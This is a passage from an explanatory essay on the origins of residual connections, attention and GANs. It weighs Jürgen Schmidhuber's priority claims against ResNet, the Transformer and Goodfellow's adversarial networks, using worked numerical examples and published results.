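The layers inside H now only have to learn the difference between the desired output and the input, which is the "residual" of the name. If copying is best, training can push H towards zero. The connection has no weights of its own and needs almost no extra computation, so the group could compare networks that were otherwise identical. These are the shares of ImageNet photographs for which each network's first guess was wrong:

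| Layers | Plain network | With residual connections |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 27.94% | 27.88% |
| 34 | 28.54% | 25.03% |

At 18 layers the connections sped up training but made almost no difference to accuracy. They made the 34-layer network more accurate than the 18-layer one, whereas without them it had been less accurate. The group then built a 152-layer network, which still took less computation than a well-known 19-layer network from the year before. A combination of six residual networks won the 2015 ImageNet competition. The right label was missing from its top five guesses for 3.57% of the test images, compared with 6.66% for the best 2014 entry the group listed.

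On CIFAR-10, a 110-layer residual network averaged 6.61% error, while a plain network of the same depth had an error rate above 60%. A 1,202-layer residual network also trained without difficulty, but its error was higher, at 7.93%. He and colleagues attributed this to overfitting, meaning that the network was so large that it had fitted the quirks of a small training set.

Kaiming He and colleagues concluded that vanishing gradients were an unlikely cause of the degradation in their plain networks. These networks used batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network to a standard range, and the researchers checked that the error signals going backwards were a healthy size. Their conclusion fits poorly with Schmidhuber's history, in which ResNet is the last step in solving the vanishing gradient problem that Hochreiter identified.

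However, three months later the same four researchers moved much closer to Hochreiter's explanation in *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2016). They examined what happens if each shortcut multiplies its input by a number λ. The signal passing back along the shortcuts then contains the product of all the λs, which shrinks towards zero if they are below 1 and explodes if they are above it. This is the 1991 argument with layers in place of time steps. With λ equal to 1, each layer's factor is 1 + H′(x), where H′ is the slope of H. If that slope is 0.01 everywhere, 100 plain layers shrink the signal by a factor of 10²⁰⁰, while 100 residual layers multiply it by about 2.7.

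Gradients are probably not the whole explanation, though. *ResNets Are Deeper Than You Think* (2025) cites two later studies in which residual networks still did better than plain networks carefully designed to avoid the numerical problems. Dherin and Munn say it is still an open question why depth helps so much.

### Is ResNet a highway network with its gates open?

Schmidhuber's group has long described ResNet as a highway network whose gates are always open. This is correct for the general highway equation. Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016) point out in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation* that the highway layer becomes H(x) + x if the gates T and C are both 1. Strictly, the gates have to be removed, because the S-shaped function that computes them never quite reaches 1, so training cannot open them fully.

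The claim fails for the networks the group trained in 2015. Those networks set C to 1 − T, so opening one gate closes the other. In the earlier example, where x is 2 and H(x) is 0.5, a coupled layer can only produce values between 0.5 and 2, so no setting of T gives the 2.5 that a residual layer produces.

Greff and colleagues reply that if the inner function of a residual layer is T(x) × (H(x) − x), adding x gives exactly the coupled highway layer. In the example, 0.1 × (0.5 − 2) is −0.15, and adding 2 gives 1.85 as before. The algebra is correct, but it makes the highway network a special case of the residual network, and the priority claim depends on the reverse. The reply also assumes an inner function that contains a gate, and ResNet's has none.

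Trained highway and residual networks behave alike when a single layer is deleted. Greff and colleagues describe experiments in which both usually lost only a little accuracy, whereas deleting any layer from a plain 15-layer network raised its CIFAR-10 error to around 90%, the same as guessing. In both types, most layers seem to make small corrections to their input, so later layers still work when one is missing.

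In the 2016 follow-up, He's group tested whether the gates help or hurt by changing only the 54 shortcuts in the 110-layer CIFAR-10 network. Coupled gates gave 8.70% error at best, compared with 6.61% for the unchanged network, and training failed altogether with starting biases from 0 to −5. Fixing both gates at 0.5 gave 12.35% error. In that case the shortcuts alone pass on 0.5⁵⁴ of the signal, which is practically nothing, so the network has to rely on its weighted layers.

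Coupled gates weaken the layers whenever they strengthen the shortcut. At a bias of −6, the carry weight starts at about 0.9975, so 54 shortcuts in a row still pass on 87% of the signal. But T starts at about 0.0025, so the layers contribute almost nothing. When the group gated only the shortcut and left the layers at full strength, the same bias gave an error of 6.91%, nearly as good as with no gate.

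Greff and colleagues objected that He's group had weakened the gates. In the original highway networks, each gate took input from the same patch of the image as the layer it controlled, but in the follow-up by He's group, it took input from only a single position. With full-sized gates, a 50-layer highway network trained easily on ImageNet without tuning the bias, and it nearly matched a residual network with about the same number of weights. On a language task, the gated network had clearly lower (better) perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between.

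| Test | Residual | Highway, coupled gates |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 error, 110 layers (He and colleagues) | 6.61% | 8.70% |
| ImageNet top-five error, 50 layers (Greff and colleagues) | 7.17% | 7.53% |
| Perplexity of a language model (Greff and colleagues) | 91.32 | 79.13 |

Each team tested its own invention against a rival's and found conditions that suited its own. The objection about the gates seems right, since full-sized gates removed the training failures, although the two teams used different depths and different images. So highway networks were a working solution to the depth problem, and ResNet was a simpler one that did slightly better on images. Gating did not always make extra depth useful. *Residual LSTM* describes a gated speech-recognition network that made more errors with eight layers than with three.

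### Older shortcuts and the argument over credit

Connections that skip layers are much older than any of these networks. The encyclopedia article *Residual neural network* traces them to Frank Rosenblatt, whose perceptrons of the early 1960s included "cross-coupled" connections. These only resemble ResNet's shortcuts, because Rosenblatt's units were on-off switches and there was no gradient to preserve.

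Kevin Lang and Michael Witbrock came closer in 1988. They trained a network with backpropagation and linked each layer to all the later ones through what they called short-cut connections. For a single shortcut, the equation is

output = H(x) + P · x

where P is a grid of adjustable weights that start at random values. Setting P so that it copies x unchanged gives ResNet's equation, which makes ResNet a special case of the 1988 design.

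Schmidhuber does not accept this as a precursor. In a passage that the writer Gwern quoted in a Hacker News discussion of *Who invented deep residual learning?* (2025), he insists that for a shortcut to count as a residual connection, "its weight must be 1.0". He argues that if the weight is far from 1, gradients again vanish or explode unless a gate controls them. By this definition, the history of residual connections starts with Hochreiter in 1991.

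Gwern gave the best answer so far, replying to the commenter imtringued that Lang and Witbrock's network had shortcuts and also trained stably, apparently by starting with small training steps. If the weight of 1 matters only because it keeps gradients under control, then another way of controlling them should arguably count too. Gwern thought the definition "seems carefully tailored to exclude all prior work". Imtringued had already conceded part of this, noting that at a fixed, finite depth many other weights can work if they are chosen to suit that depth.

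He's group also tried adjustable weights on the shortcuts, much as Lang and Witbrock had. In a 34-layer network on ImageNet, adding weights to every shortcut lowered the error slightly, from 25.03% to 24.19%. In a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10, it raised the error from 6.61% to 12.22%. The group saw similar trouble at 101 layers on ImageNet. So a fixed weight of 1 matters in very deep networks, and Schmidhuber is right that the 1988 design lacked something important. But a fixed weight hardly matters in shallower networks, so its absence is weak evidence that Lang and Witbrock had a different idea.

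The rule is also hard to apply consistently. A ten-layer highway network with the recommended bias starts with a carry weight of about 0.73, so only 4% of the signal remains after ten layers. Even the original ResNet didn't fully follow the rule, because it replaced negative numbers with zero after each addition. When He's group moved that step off the main path in 2016, the error of a 1,001-layer network on CIFAR-10 fell from 7.61% to 4.92%. A weight of 1 is not always best, either. *Residual Connections Harm Generative Representation Learning* (2026) reports that weakening the shortcuts in deeper layers improved the features that some image models learned, raising the ImageNet accuracy of a simple classifier using those features from 67.8% to 72.7%.

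He's group left a clearer record of the earlier work it knew than exists in most priority disputes. The ResNet paper cites both highway papers, lists their results beside its own, and cites the first of them as earlier evidence that adding layers can raise training error. It calls highway networks "concurrent" work, although the first highway paper had come out seven months earlier. It cites the 1997 LSTM paper only as the source of the gates. For the vanishing gradient, it cites a 1994 paper by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues rather than Hochreiter's thesis, and for older shortcuts it cites textbooks rather than Lang and Witbrock.

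"Concurrent" may be an honest description of the work, since a project of this size could easily have begun before May 2015, and one of the group's earlier papers had also reported the degradation problem. But the ResNet paper does not mention that its equation is the highway equation without the gates, or that the LSTM had the same additive path. *Astronomia ex machina* (2022), a history of neural networks in astronomy, presents ResNet as a simplified highway network. In *Five Months in Munich*, a review of several of Schmidhuber's priority claims, Andreas Maier calls Hochreiter's diagnosis and his self-connections a "foundational insight".

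ResNet therefore fails the strict test for a rediscovery, because He and colleagues knew of highway networks when they published. Its equation is a special case of the general highway equation, and it shares a principle with the LSTM and with the highway networks that Schmidhuber's group trained. If the Microsoft group had its design before reading the May report on highway networks, the two are a multiple discovery. If not, ResNet inherited the idea and made an important simplification. The published papers don't show which happened. ResNet came 24 years after Hochreiter's thesis, but for most of that time the people who had the principle were using it to give networks a longer memory. ResNet followed within seven months of the May report, which described how to use the principle to make networks deeper.

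## Attention: concurrent inventions and an equation from 1991

Residual connections carry information up through a network's layers, but a language model also has to move information from one word to another. The Transformer does this with attention, a weighted average of stored vectors (lists of numbers) whose weights the network computes from the data. Statisticians published the averaging formula in 1964, several groups of neural-network researchers developed versions of it in 2014, and Schmidhuber argues that he published the first Transformer in 1991.

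### Queries, keys and values

An attention layer starts with one vector for each word. It multiplies each vector by three matrices, which are grids of weights that training adjusts, to get a query, a key and a value. To update a word, the layer compares that word's query q with the key kᵢ of every word so far. The comparison is a dot product: multiply the matching entries of the two vectors and add up the results. A function called softmax turns these scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and the output y is the weighted average of the values vᵢ:

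y = Σᵢ αᵢ vᵢ, where αᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ)

Suppose there are two words. The first has key (1, 0) and value (4, 2), and the second has key (0, 1) and value (0, 6). If the query is (2, 1), the scores are 2 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 2 and 2 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 1. Taking exponentials gives about 7.39 and 2.72, so the weights are 0.73 and 0.27. The output is 0.73 × (4, 2) + 0.27 × (0, 6), or about (2.92, 3.08).

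In "The cat slept because it was tired", a trained network may give "it" a query that matches the key of "cat". The new vector for "it" then contains information about the cat.

### The same average in statistics

In 1964 Elizbar Nadaraya and Geoffrey Watson each published a way to estimate a curve from scattered data without assuming its shape. To predict y at a point x, we average all the observed yᵢ and give more weight to those whose xᵢ is close to x:

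ŷ(x) = Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ) yᵢ / Σⱼ K(x, xⱼ)

K, the kernel, measures closeness. An estate agent does a rough version of this calculation when pricing a house by averaging recent sales, with more weight on houses of similar size.

If x is the query, the xᵢ are the keys and the yᵢ are the values, this has the form of attention. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, write softmax attention as just such an average, with exp(q·k) as the kernel. Statisticians more often use the Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖q − k‖²/2h²), where ‖q − k‖ is the distance between the two points and h, the bandwidth, sets how quickly the weights fall with distance. The two kernels are closely related, because

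‖q − k‖² = ‖q‖² + ‖k‖² − 2 q·k

The ‖q‖² term is the same for every key, so it cancels when we divide by the total. If all the keys have the same length, ‖k‖² cancels too. That leaves exp(q·k/h²), which is softmax attention exactly when h is 1. (Transformers usually divide the scores by the square root of the number of entries in a key, which amounts to a larger h.)

Both keys in the example have length 1, so the two methods should agree. The squared distances from the query are 2 and 4, so the Gaussian kernel gives exp(−1) = 0.37 and exp(−2) = 0.14, and the weights are again 0.73 and 0.27. If the second key were (0, 2), the dot products would be equal and softmax would weight the two values equally. But the Gaussian weights would be 0.82 and 0.18, because the longer key lies farther from the query.

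Under these conditions the averaging step is the same computation, but in kernel regression the keys and values come directly from the data, and the statistician chooses only the kernel and the bandwidth. A Transformer learns its three matrices, so training determines which words count as close and what information they pass on. Closeness can also be one-way, so the query for "it" can match the key for "cat" without the query for "cat" matching the key for "it". Kernel regression is therefore a special case of an attention layer in which the matrices leave their inputs unchanged. Like Markov's urn, it lacks the part that people later wanted the method for, in this case the learned matrices.

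The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* introduces attention through Nadaraya and Watson's formula. Dzmitry Bahdanau, first author of the 2014 paper that brought attention into machine translation, describes reaching the idea in a different way.

### Three groups in 2014

In December 2024 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published an email that Bahdanau had sent him about two years earlier. In 2014 Bahdanau was an intern in Yoshua Bengio's lab in Montreal and joined a translation project with Kyunghyun Cho. Their system used one recurrent network, the encoder, to compress the original sentence into a single vector of fixed size, and another, the decoder, to write the translation from that vector. A fifty-word sentence had to fit into the same space as a five-word one, and Bahdanau was very sceptical that this could work well.

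Bahdanau first imagined two cursors, one moving through the original and one through the translation, with the program adding up the probabilities of all their possible paths. Cho recognised this as equivalent to an existing model by Alex Graves, and it would have been too hard to build in the five weeks left of the internship. He then tried moving both cursors forward in step, which worked to some extent but couldn't handle languages that put words in different orders.

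He solved this by letting the decoder learn where to look in the original text. He remembered translation exercises at school, in which his eyes moved back and forth between the two texts. For each new word of the translation, the network scored every position in the original, turned the scores into weights with softmax, and took a weighted average of the encoder's vectors. He recalls that it worked on the first try. He called the system RNNSearch, and Bengio added the word "attention" during one of the last edits to the paper. RNNSearch ran on one GPU, a graphics chip used for neural networks, and the group hurried to publish because a Google team was somewhat ahead with a translation model that ran on eight.

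The score in the 2014 paper comes from a small network instead of a dot product:

scoreⱼ = a · tanh(W s + U hⱼ)

Here s is the decoder's current state, hⱼ is the encoder's vector for position j, and tanh is an S-shaped function. Training adjusts a, W and U. The vector hⱼ is both the key and the value.

About six weeks later, Bahdanau's group saw *Neural Turing Machines*, in which Graves and colleagues at DeepMind attached a memory to a neural network. To read from the memory, the network compares a key with every row, applies softmax to the scores and averages the rows using the resulting weights. Bahdanau calls this exactly the same idea, reached for a different reason. The formulas differ slightly because Graves's group scored rows by the angle between vectors and also let the network move through the memory by position. On the strict scale, the two methods count as a shared principle,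 though they are almost the same computation. Their timing makes them a multiple discovery.

*Memory Networks*, which Jason Weston and colleagues at Facebook published the same autumn, was less similar. Their network picked the single best-matching memory instead of averaging. This on-off choice lacked a useful slope, the same problem that blocked training in the 1960s, so the training data had to include labels for the correct memories. A 2015 follow-up used softmax and no longer needed those labels.

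Bahdanau wrote that his invention was independent of both papers, but that he may have read a 2013 paper by Graves on handwriting. In that paper, a network turned text into pen strokes using a weighted average of the characters, with weights that depended on their position. If Bahdanau had read it, two of the three inventions in 2014 had a common source.

He thinks attention would soon have appeared without him or Graves. He considers it a "nearly obvious" idea that had to wait until GPUs were fast enough for people to take deep learning seriously. Three similar designs in about two months are good evidence that the idea was easy to come up with in 2014, but weaker evidence that it was easy earlier. All three groups had only recently acquired the same tools and a reason to use them on text or memory.

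### What the Transformer added

In RNNSearch, attention helped a recurrent network. In 2017 Ashish Vaswani and seven colleagues at Google removed the recurrent network and used only attention to move information between words. One of them, Uszkoreit (2017), announced in *Transformer* that the new design had beaten recurrent and convolutional networks at translating English into German.

The Transformer uses self-attention, in which the queries, keys and values all come from the same text. This wasn't new either, and Irie and Gershman (2025) cite examples from 2016 in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*. Vaswani's group built a complete design around it. Each layer runs several attention calculations, called heads, side by side, so that one head can link a pronoun to its noun while another links a verb to its subject. A small two-layer network then processes each word's vector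 separately. Both parts have residual connections and a normalization step. Because a weighted average ignores word order, the group also added a position signal to each word's vector.

Removing the recurrence made training much faster. A recurrent network must finish word 99 before it can start word 100, whereas a Transformer can process every word of a training text at once, using a mask that hides later words from earlier ones. But the Transformer must compare every word with every earlier word. A text of 1,000 words takes about half a million comparisons per head, and one of 100,000 words about 5 billion.

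The Transformer inherited attention from Bahdanau's paper, which Vaswani's group cited. Both use the same averaging step but different scoring rules. Bahdanau says he hadn't foreseen attention as a network's basic operation. When he read the 2017 Transformer paper, he told his labmates that recurrent networks were dead.

### The fast-weight equation

Schmidhuber's claim rests on a kind of network that stores recent information in fast weights. Unlike ordinary weights, which stay fixed after training, these change while the network processes its input.

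Schmidhuber (1991), in *Learning Temporary Variable Binding with Dynamic Links*, described two networks that both receive the input. The first, the slow network, learns by gradient descent in the usual way, and its outputs are changes to the weights of the second, the fast network. In the simplest arrangement the slow network has one output for every fast weight. If the fast network has 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, that means a million outputs. Schmidhuber's cheaper alternative was one output for each unit at either end of the connections, 2,000 in all. The change to the weight between units a and b is then the product of their two outputs:

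Δwₐᵦ = sₐ × sᵦ

To see what this has to do with attention, we can remove the softmax and use the raw scores as weights:

y = Σᵢ vᵢ (kᵢ·q)

We can now change the order of the multiplications. Let v ⊗ k, the outer product of v and k, be the matrix whose entry in row a and column b is the a-th entry of v times the b-th entry of k. Multiplying this matrix by q gives v (k·q), so

y = (Σᵢ vᵢ ⊗ kᵢ) q = W q

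The matrix W doesn't depend on the query, so the network can build it up one word at a time:

Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ + vₜ ⊗ kₜ

yₜ = Wₜ qₜ

This is Schmidhuber's product rule with a plain sum. The slow network produces a key and a value and adds their outer product to the fast weights. In the earlier example, the first word contributes a matrix with rows (4, 0) and (2, 0), and the second contributes one with rows (0, 0) and (0, 6). Their sum W has rows (4, 0) and (2, 6). Multiplying W by the query (2, 1) gives (4 × 2 + 0 × 1, 2 × 2 + 6 × 1) = (8, 10). Attention without softmax gives the same result, 2 × (4, 2) + 1 × (0, 6) = (8, 10). Once the network has updated W, it can discard the keys and values.

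In 2020 Angelos Katharopoulos and colleagues introduced a "linear Transformer" that works in this way, and a year later Schlag and colleagues pointed out that it was equivalent to the fast-weight networks of the 1990s. Irie and Gershman note that the same derivation had already appeared in 2016, in work connecting fast weights with attention. They trace the underlying algebra to a 1964 result by Aizerman and colleagues, who showed that one can run a perceptron from either its weights or its stored examples.

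The 1991 design differs from the linear Transformer in two ways. First, it has no separate query, and the fast network reads the memory with its raw input x. In the plain linear case this loses nothing, because the slow network can learn to build the query matrix Q into the keys, since k·(Qx) equals (Qᵀk)·x, where Qᵀ is Q with its rows and columns swapped.

The other, more important difference is that in the experiments, an S-shaped function squashed each fast weight into the range from 0 to 1 after every update. With the settings in the paper, a weight of 0.6 that receives no further changes becomes 0.73 at the next step, then 0.91, then 0.98, so it can't hold the running sum that the equivalence needs. But Schmidhuber defined the general rule for any smooth update function, including a plain sum. Apart from normalization, basic linear attention is therefore a special case of the general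 1991 rule, though not of the version he tested.

The tests were tiny. Klaus Bergner, a student, ran two of them. In the first, the network received a stream of events labelled A, B and C and had to turn on its output at the first B after each A. The fast network had three weights. It learned the task within 800 time steps using the product rule and within 300 using one output per weight. In the second, the network had to remember in which of three parking slots a driver had left a car. The reported solution used one output per weight, so in this paper the product rule, which resembles attention, had solved only the first task.

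### What softmax adds

The linear Transformer also normalizes its output. It passes the queries and keys through a function that makes their entries positive, then divides the output by the sum of the scores. In the example, the entries are already suitable and the scores sum to 3, so (8, 10) becomes (2.67, 3.33), an average of the values with weights of 2/3 and 1/3. The 1991 design had no such step, but this turned out to be unimportant. Schlag and colleagues got better results when they removed the division and rescaled the queries and keys instead.

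Softmax is harder to do without, because it can put nearly all the weight on one word. If we multiply the query by 10, the scores become 20 and 10, and softmax gives the first word more than 99.99% of the weight. Normalized linear attention still gives weights of 2/3 and 1/3. Softmax can therefore pick one word out of thousands. But we can't move exp(q·k) into a fixed-size matrix as we did with the plain dot product, so the network has to keep every key and value. Irie and Gershman point out that without softmax, keeping them all would be useless, since the matrix gives the same answers.

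The fixed matrix also fills up. It returns a value without interference only if that value's key is perpendicular to all the others, and there can be only as many mutually perpendicular keys as there are numbers in a key. The keys in the example have two numbers, so two pairs fill the matrix. If we add a third pair, with key (0.6, 0.8) and value (5, 0), then reading with the first key returns (7, 2) instead of (4, 2).

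Schlag and colleagues measured this limit by having networks memorize between 20 and 600 random pairs and then recall one of them. With 64-number keys, the basic linear Transformer started making errors at about 60 pairs. Functions that expanded the keys to 128, 256 or 384 numbers raised the limit roughly in proportion. Softmax attention did best, but even it had trouble learning the task perfectly with more than 500 pairs.

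Their remedy was to let the network correct its memory as well as add to it. Before storing a new value, the network reads out what the key currently returns and stores only the difference:

Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ + β (vₜ − Wₜ₋₁kₜ) ⊗ kₜ

The network computes β, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the old value to replace. Suppose we want to change the first word's value from (4, 2) to (1, 1) in the original two-word memory. Simple addition would make the first key return (5, 3). With β equal to 1, the new rule makes it return (1, 1) and leaves the second word's value unchanged.

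This update is Widrow and Hoff's 1960 rule, usually called the delta rule, which Rumelhart later extended to get backpropagation. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of the theory of language models, derives it as one step of gradient descent on the regression problem of finding a matrix W that maps each key to its value. A delta-rule layer therefore trains a very small linear model while it processes its input, even after its ordinary weights have stopped changing.

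Schlag and colleagues compared the rules on Wikipedia articles, using models with 40 million and 90 million weights. These are the perplexities on test articles, where lower is better:

| Model | 40 million weights | 90 million weights |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax Transformer | 34.1 | 29.6 |
| Linear Transformer, addition only | 38.3 | 33.0 |
| Linear Transformer, delta rule | 35.5 | 31.5 |

The delta rule closed two-thirds of the gap to softmax in the smaller model and somewhat less than half in the larger one. Its advantage over addition was far greater when the models carried their memory from one stretch of text to the next without clearing it. Perplexity rose above 260 with addition alone but was 29.4 with the delta rule. Transformer-XL, a softmax model that keeps a window of earlier text, scored 65.5 with the same amount of memory, 30.1 with eight times as much, and 25.5 with about 48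 times as much. Linear memory with the delta rule was therefore very good for its size, but softmax was still better when memory was plentiful.

### Does the Transformer date from 1991?

In *Deep Learning*, a history of his lab that he has since updated several times, Schmidhuber (2019) says that in March 1991 he published "the first Transformer variant", now known as the unnormalized linear Transformer. His case is better than critics of his priority claims might expect. In his system, a slow network learned by gradient descent what to store, as a Transformer learns its keys and values, and a 1993 follow-up described learning "internal spotlights of attention". To explain the missing softmax, he says that computing was about a million times more expensive than in 2022, and that he believes no journal would have accepted a network whose computation grew with the square of the input's length.

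The fast-weight work can fairly be said to map cleanly onto the linear Transformer of 2020. Maier writes that it maps cleanly onto the 2017 Transformer, but that model uses softmax, and experiments by Schmidhuber's own group show that this makes a large difference. Irie and Gershman, one of whom worked on those experiments, write that the plain linear version "largely lags behind" the softmax one in practice. The high price of computing may explain why nobody used softmax attention on long texts in 1991, but it doesn't make linear attention equivalent to softmax attention.

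The claim also depends on using "Transformer" to mean the attention step alone. A Transformer also needs a stack of attention layers with several heads, residual connections and position signals, which the 1991 paper didn't describe.

If the equation alone establishes priority, 1991 is too late. Irie and Gershman note that Teuvo Kohonen's "correlation matrix memory" of 1972 stored pairs by adding outer products into a matrix and read them by multiplying that matrix by a query, and that related designs go back to the early 1960s. Schlag and colleagues reply that somebody had to supply the patterns in those systems, whereas the fast-weight networks learned their own. That is a good reason to regard the 1991 work as a real advance over Kohonen's, and similar reasoning supports counting the 2017 work by Vaswani's group as a real advance over the fast-weight networks.

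Schmidhuber acknowledged in the 1991 paper that his general update equation was essentially the same as one Möller and Thrun had published the year before. He presented exact gradient descent as his addition.

The fast-weight network and the 2017 Transformer therefore share a principle, but no documented lineage connects them. Vaswani's group cited Bahdanau's paper but not the fast-weight papers. The 1991 rule has a much stronger claim to priority over the linear Transformer, because their equations match. Whether the linear Transformer was a rediscovery depends on whether Katharopoulos and colleagues knew the older work. Schmidhuber could more accurately claim that he published learned linear attention 29 years before it was given that name.

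### Linear attention in current models

After 2021, researchers began to build directly on the fast-weight papers, so the connection to 1991 became a documented lineage. The delta-rule network of Schlag and colleagues was slow to train on long texts until 2024, when Songlin Yang and colleagues found a way to train it in parallel. Such programs split the text into chunks. They compare the words within each chunk as ordinary attention does, then pass only the matrix on to the next chunk.

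Other groups added a decay factor λ, so that old information fades:

Wₜ = λₜ Wₜ₋₁ + vₜ ⊗ kₜ

This is the LSTM's forget gate applied to a matrix. Irie and Gershman show that several models with unrelated names differ mainly in how they set λ. RetNet uses a constant, while Mamba2 computes a new value for each word. Yang and colleagues combined decay with the delta rule in Gated DeltaNet. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) describes the delta rule as correcting what a key returns and the gate as controlling how much of the memory to keep.

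Developers now mostly use these layers alongside softmax attention. *Kimi Linear* (2025), from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes a model in which three of every four attention layers use a refined version of Gated DeltaNet and the fourth uses full attention. Only the full-attention layers store a growing list of keys and values, so the list takes up to 75% less memory. With a million tokens (words or pieces of words) of text, the model generated output up to six times as fast as one with only full attention, and it scored higher on Moonshot's tests. Alibaba's Qwen3.5, released in February 2026, also combines the two kinds of layer. Researchers are still modifying the linear layers. *Complex KDA* (2026), for example, extends Moonshot's version.

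Linear and softmax layers seem to do different jobs in hybrid models. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) reports that the linear layers help build the query, which the softmax layers then use to find the right item in the text. This fits the 2021 memory tests, in which a fixed matrix was efficient but could not match softmax at recalling one item among hundreds.

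## Adversarial and Hopfield networks: disputed likeness and disputed credit

Schmidhuber also claims priority for the principle behind generative adversarial networks (GANs), which became a standard way to generate realistic pictures, including deepfakes. Both sides have published arguments about the mathematics. A separate dispute concerns Hopfield networks, an early model of memory. It intensified in October 2024, when the physicist John Hopfield shared the Nobel Prize in Physics with Hinton.

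### How a GAN works

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, described two networks with opposite goals, which they compared to counterfeiters and the police. The generator, G, turns a list of random numbers z into an example, such as a picture of a face. The discriminator, D, takes in a picture and outputs the probability that it came from the training data and not from the generator. One formula governs both:

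min_G max_D V(D, G) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

E is an average over real pictures x in the first term and over the generator's random inputs z in the second. Training alternates between changing D's weights to raise V and changing G's weights to lower it.

Suppose D gives a real photograph a probability of 0.8 and a generated one 0.3. Then V is log 0.8 + log 0.7, or about −0.58. If G improves until D gives its picture 0.6, V falls to log 0.8 + log 0.4, or about −1.14. G never receives a real photograph. Backpropagation runs from D's output through D to the pixels of the generated picture, and from there into G, whose weights change to raise D's output.

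For any fixed generator, the best possible discriminator is

D(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_G(x))

where p_data and p_G are the probabilities of x in the training data and in the generator's output. If some kind of picture is three times as common in the data, the best output for it is 0.75. Goodfellow's group proved that against this discriminator, V is lowest when the two distributions are identical. D is then 0.5 for every picture and V is −log 4, or about −1.39. The proof assumes that training can find any function at all, which real networks can't guarantee.

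In practice, the formula can also leave the generator learning very slowly at first. Early on, D might give a generated picture a probability of only 0.01 of being real. If D ends in an S-shaped function, the slope of log(1 − D) with respect to that function's input then has a size of 0.01, too small to teach the generator much. The group suggested raising log D(G(z)) instead, which has a slope of 0.99 at the same point. With that change, the goals of D and the generator are no longer exact opposites. Goodfellow later wrote in *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) that the pure minimax game is mostly of interest because it is easy to analyse.

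The GAN's first results were similar to those of earlier methods. On handwritten digits it scored 225 on a rough measure of likelihood, against 214 for the best of three earlier methods. On faces it scored 2,057, below the best earlier result of 2,110. Its main attraction was simplicity, since it needed only backpropagation and avoided the long chains of random sampling that rival methods used.

### Curiosity and predictability

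Schmidhuber's 1990 system was a design for an agent that explores its surroundings without a teacher. One network, the controller, chooses an action, and a second, the world model, predicts what the action will do. Training adjusts the world model to reduce its prediction error and the controller to increase that error, so the agent keeps choosing actions with surprising results until the world model has learned to predict them. A known flaw is that the agent could get stuck in front of a television showing static, which never becomes predictable. In 1991 Schmidhuber proposed rewarding improvements in prediction instead of errors.

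Schmidhuber (2019), in *Generative Adversarial Networks are Special Cases of Artificial Curiosity (1990)*, turns this system into a GAN by choosing a particular environment. The controller gets no input, and its only action is to output a picture. In a fixed fraction of cases, a real picture from a training set replaces it. The environment then returns 1 if the picture is in the training set and 0 if it isn't, and the world model predicts that number.

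The labels differ slightly. Schmidhuber's environment labels a picture by whether it is in the training set, whereas a GAN labels it by whether it came from the training set or the generator. If the training set contains only a circle and a square, and the generator draws each perfectly half the time, a GAN's best discriminator outputs 0.5 and training has reached its goal. In Schmidhuber's environment, every picture would be labeled 1, the world model would learn to predict 1, and the controller could raise the error only by drawing something else. This hardly matters with photographs, because a generator almost never reproduces a training picture exactly.

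If we let the environment report the picture's origin and use equal numbers of real and generated pictures, the two games are very close. Write M for the world model and C for a picture from the controller. The 1990 system used squared errors, so the formula becomes

max_C min_M E[(1 − M(x))²] + E[M(C)²]

The best M is again p_data / (p_data + p_C), and the controller does best when its pictures have the same distribution as the data. So in this environment the curious system would learn the same thing as a GAN. The choice between squares and logarithms doesn't separate the two either, since researchers later built GANs with squared errors.

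Schmidhuber's other candidate is predictability minimization, from 1991. An encoder network represents each example as a short list of numbers, called a code, and a predictor network predicts each number from the others. Training adjusts the predictor to reduce its error and the encoder to increase it. Suppose an encoder represents animals with one number for feathers and one for beaks. Either number is easy to predict from the other, so training pushes the encoder to replace one of them with something unrelated. Ideally, the code becomes a set of independent yes-or-no features.

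| | GAN, 2014 | Curiosity, 1990 | Predictability minimization, 1991 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First network's output | An imitation of the data | An action | A code for an example |
| Second network's prediction | Real or generated? | The action's effect | Each number in the code, from the others |
| Source of variety | Random numbers at the input | Random units inside the network | The examples themselves |
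| Purpose | Generate new data | Explore | Find independent features |

All three systems train one network to raise an error that another network lowers. But GANs became famous for imitating a set of examples, which neither older system did. Predictability minimization could have done this with a decoder that turns codes back into data, because decoding random codes would produce new examples. One of the early papers had an optional decoder, but Schmidhuber acknowledges that, as far as he knows, no paper on the method explicitly mentioned this use.

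I would therefore be wrong to call either system a GAN under another name.

The 2019 paper supplies the environment that turns curiosity into a GAN, and choosing that environment is a much bigger step than setting a gate to 1. On the published evidence, GANs share a principle with both systems.

### What Goodfellow's group knew

The June 2014 preprint of *Generative Adversarial Nets* doesn't mention predictability minimization. In the version published that December, Goodfellow's group called predictability minimization the most relevant earlier work on competing networks and listed three differences. They wrote that competition is the only thing that trains a GAN, whereas predictability minimization adds competition as a side condition to a network learning another task. They also pointed out that the older method's two networks compete over single numbers, while a GAN's generator passes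 a whole picture to its opponent. They described the older method as ordinary minimization, not a minimax game.

Schmidhuber's reply is convincing on the first and last of these points. He quotes his group's 1996 paper, in which the code units "maximize essentially the same objective function the predictors try to minimize", and notes that the experiments involved no other task. But the networks still differ in what they exchange, and that is the difference that matters most for generating pictures.

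Neither version of the GAN paper discusses the 1990 curiosity system or a 2010 blog post by Olli Niemitalo, who proposed a way to train networks to fill in missing data. Schmidhuber classes Niemitalo's design as a conditional GAN, meaning one whose generator receives some context, such as the surviving part of a damaged picture. The design added no random numbers, so the same context always produced the same output. It is closer to a GAN than anything from 1990 or 1991 because its purpose was to generate plausible data. If Goodfellow's group hadn't seen the post, this case is the best candidate here for a strict rediscovery, with a lag of four years instead of 24.

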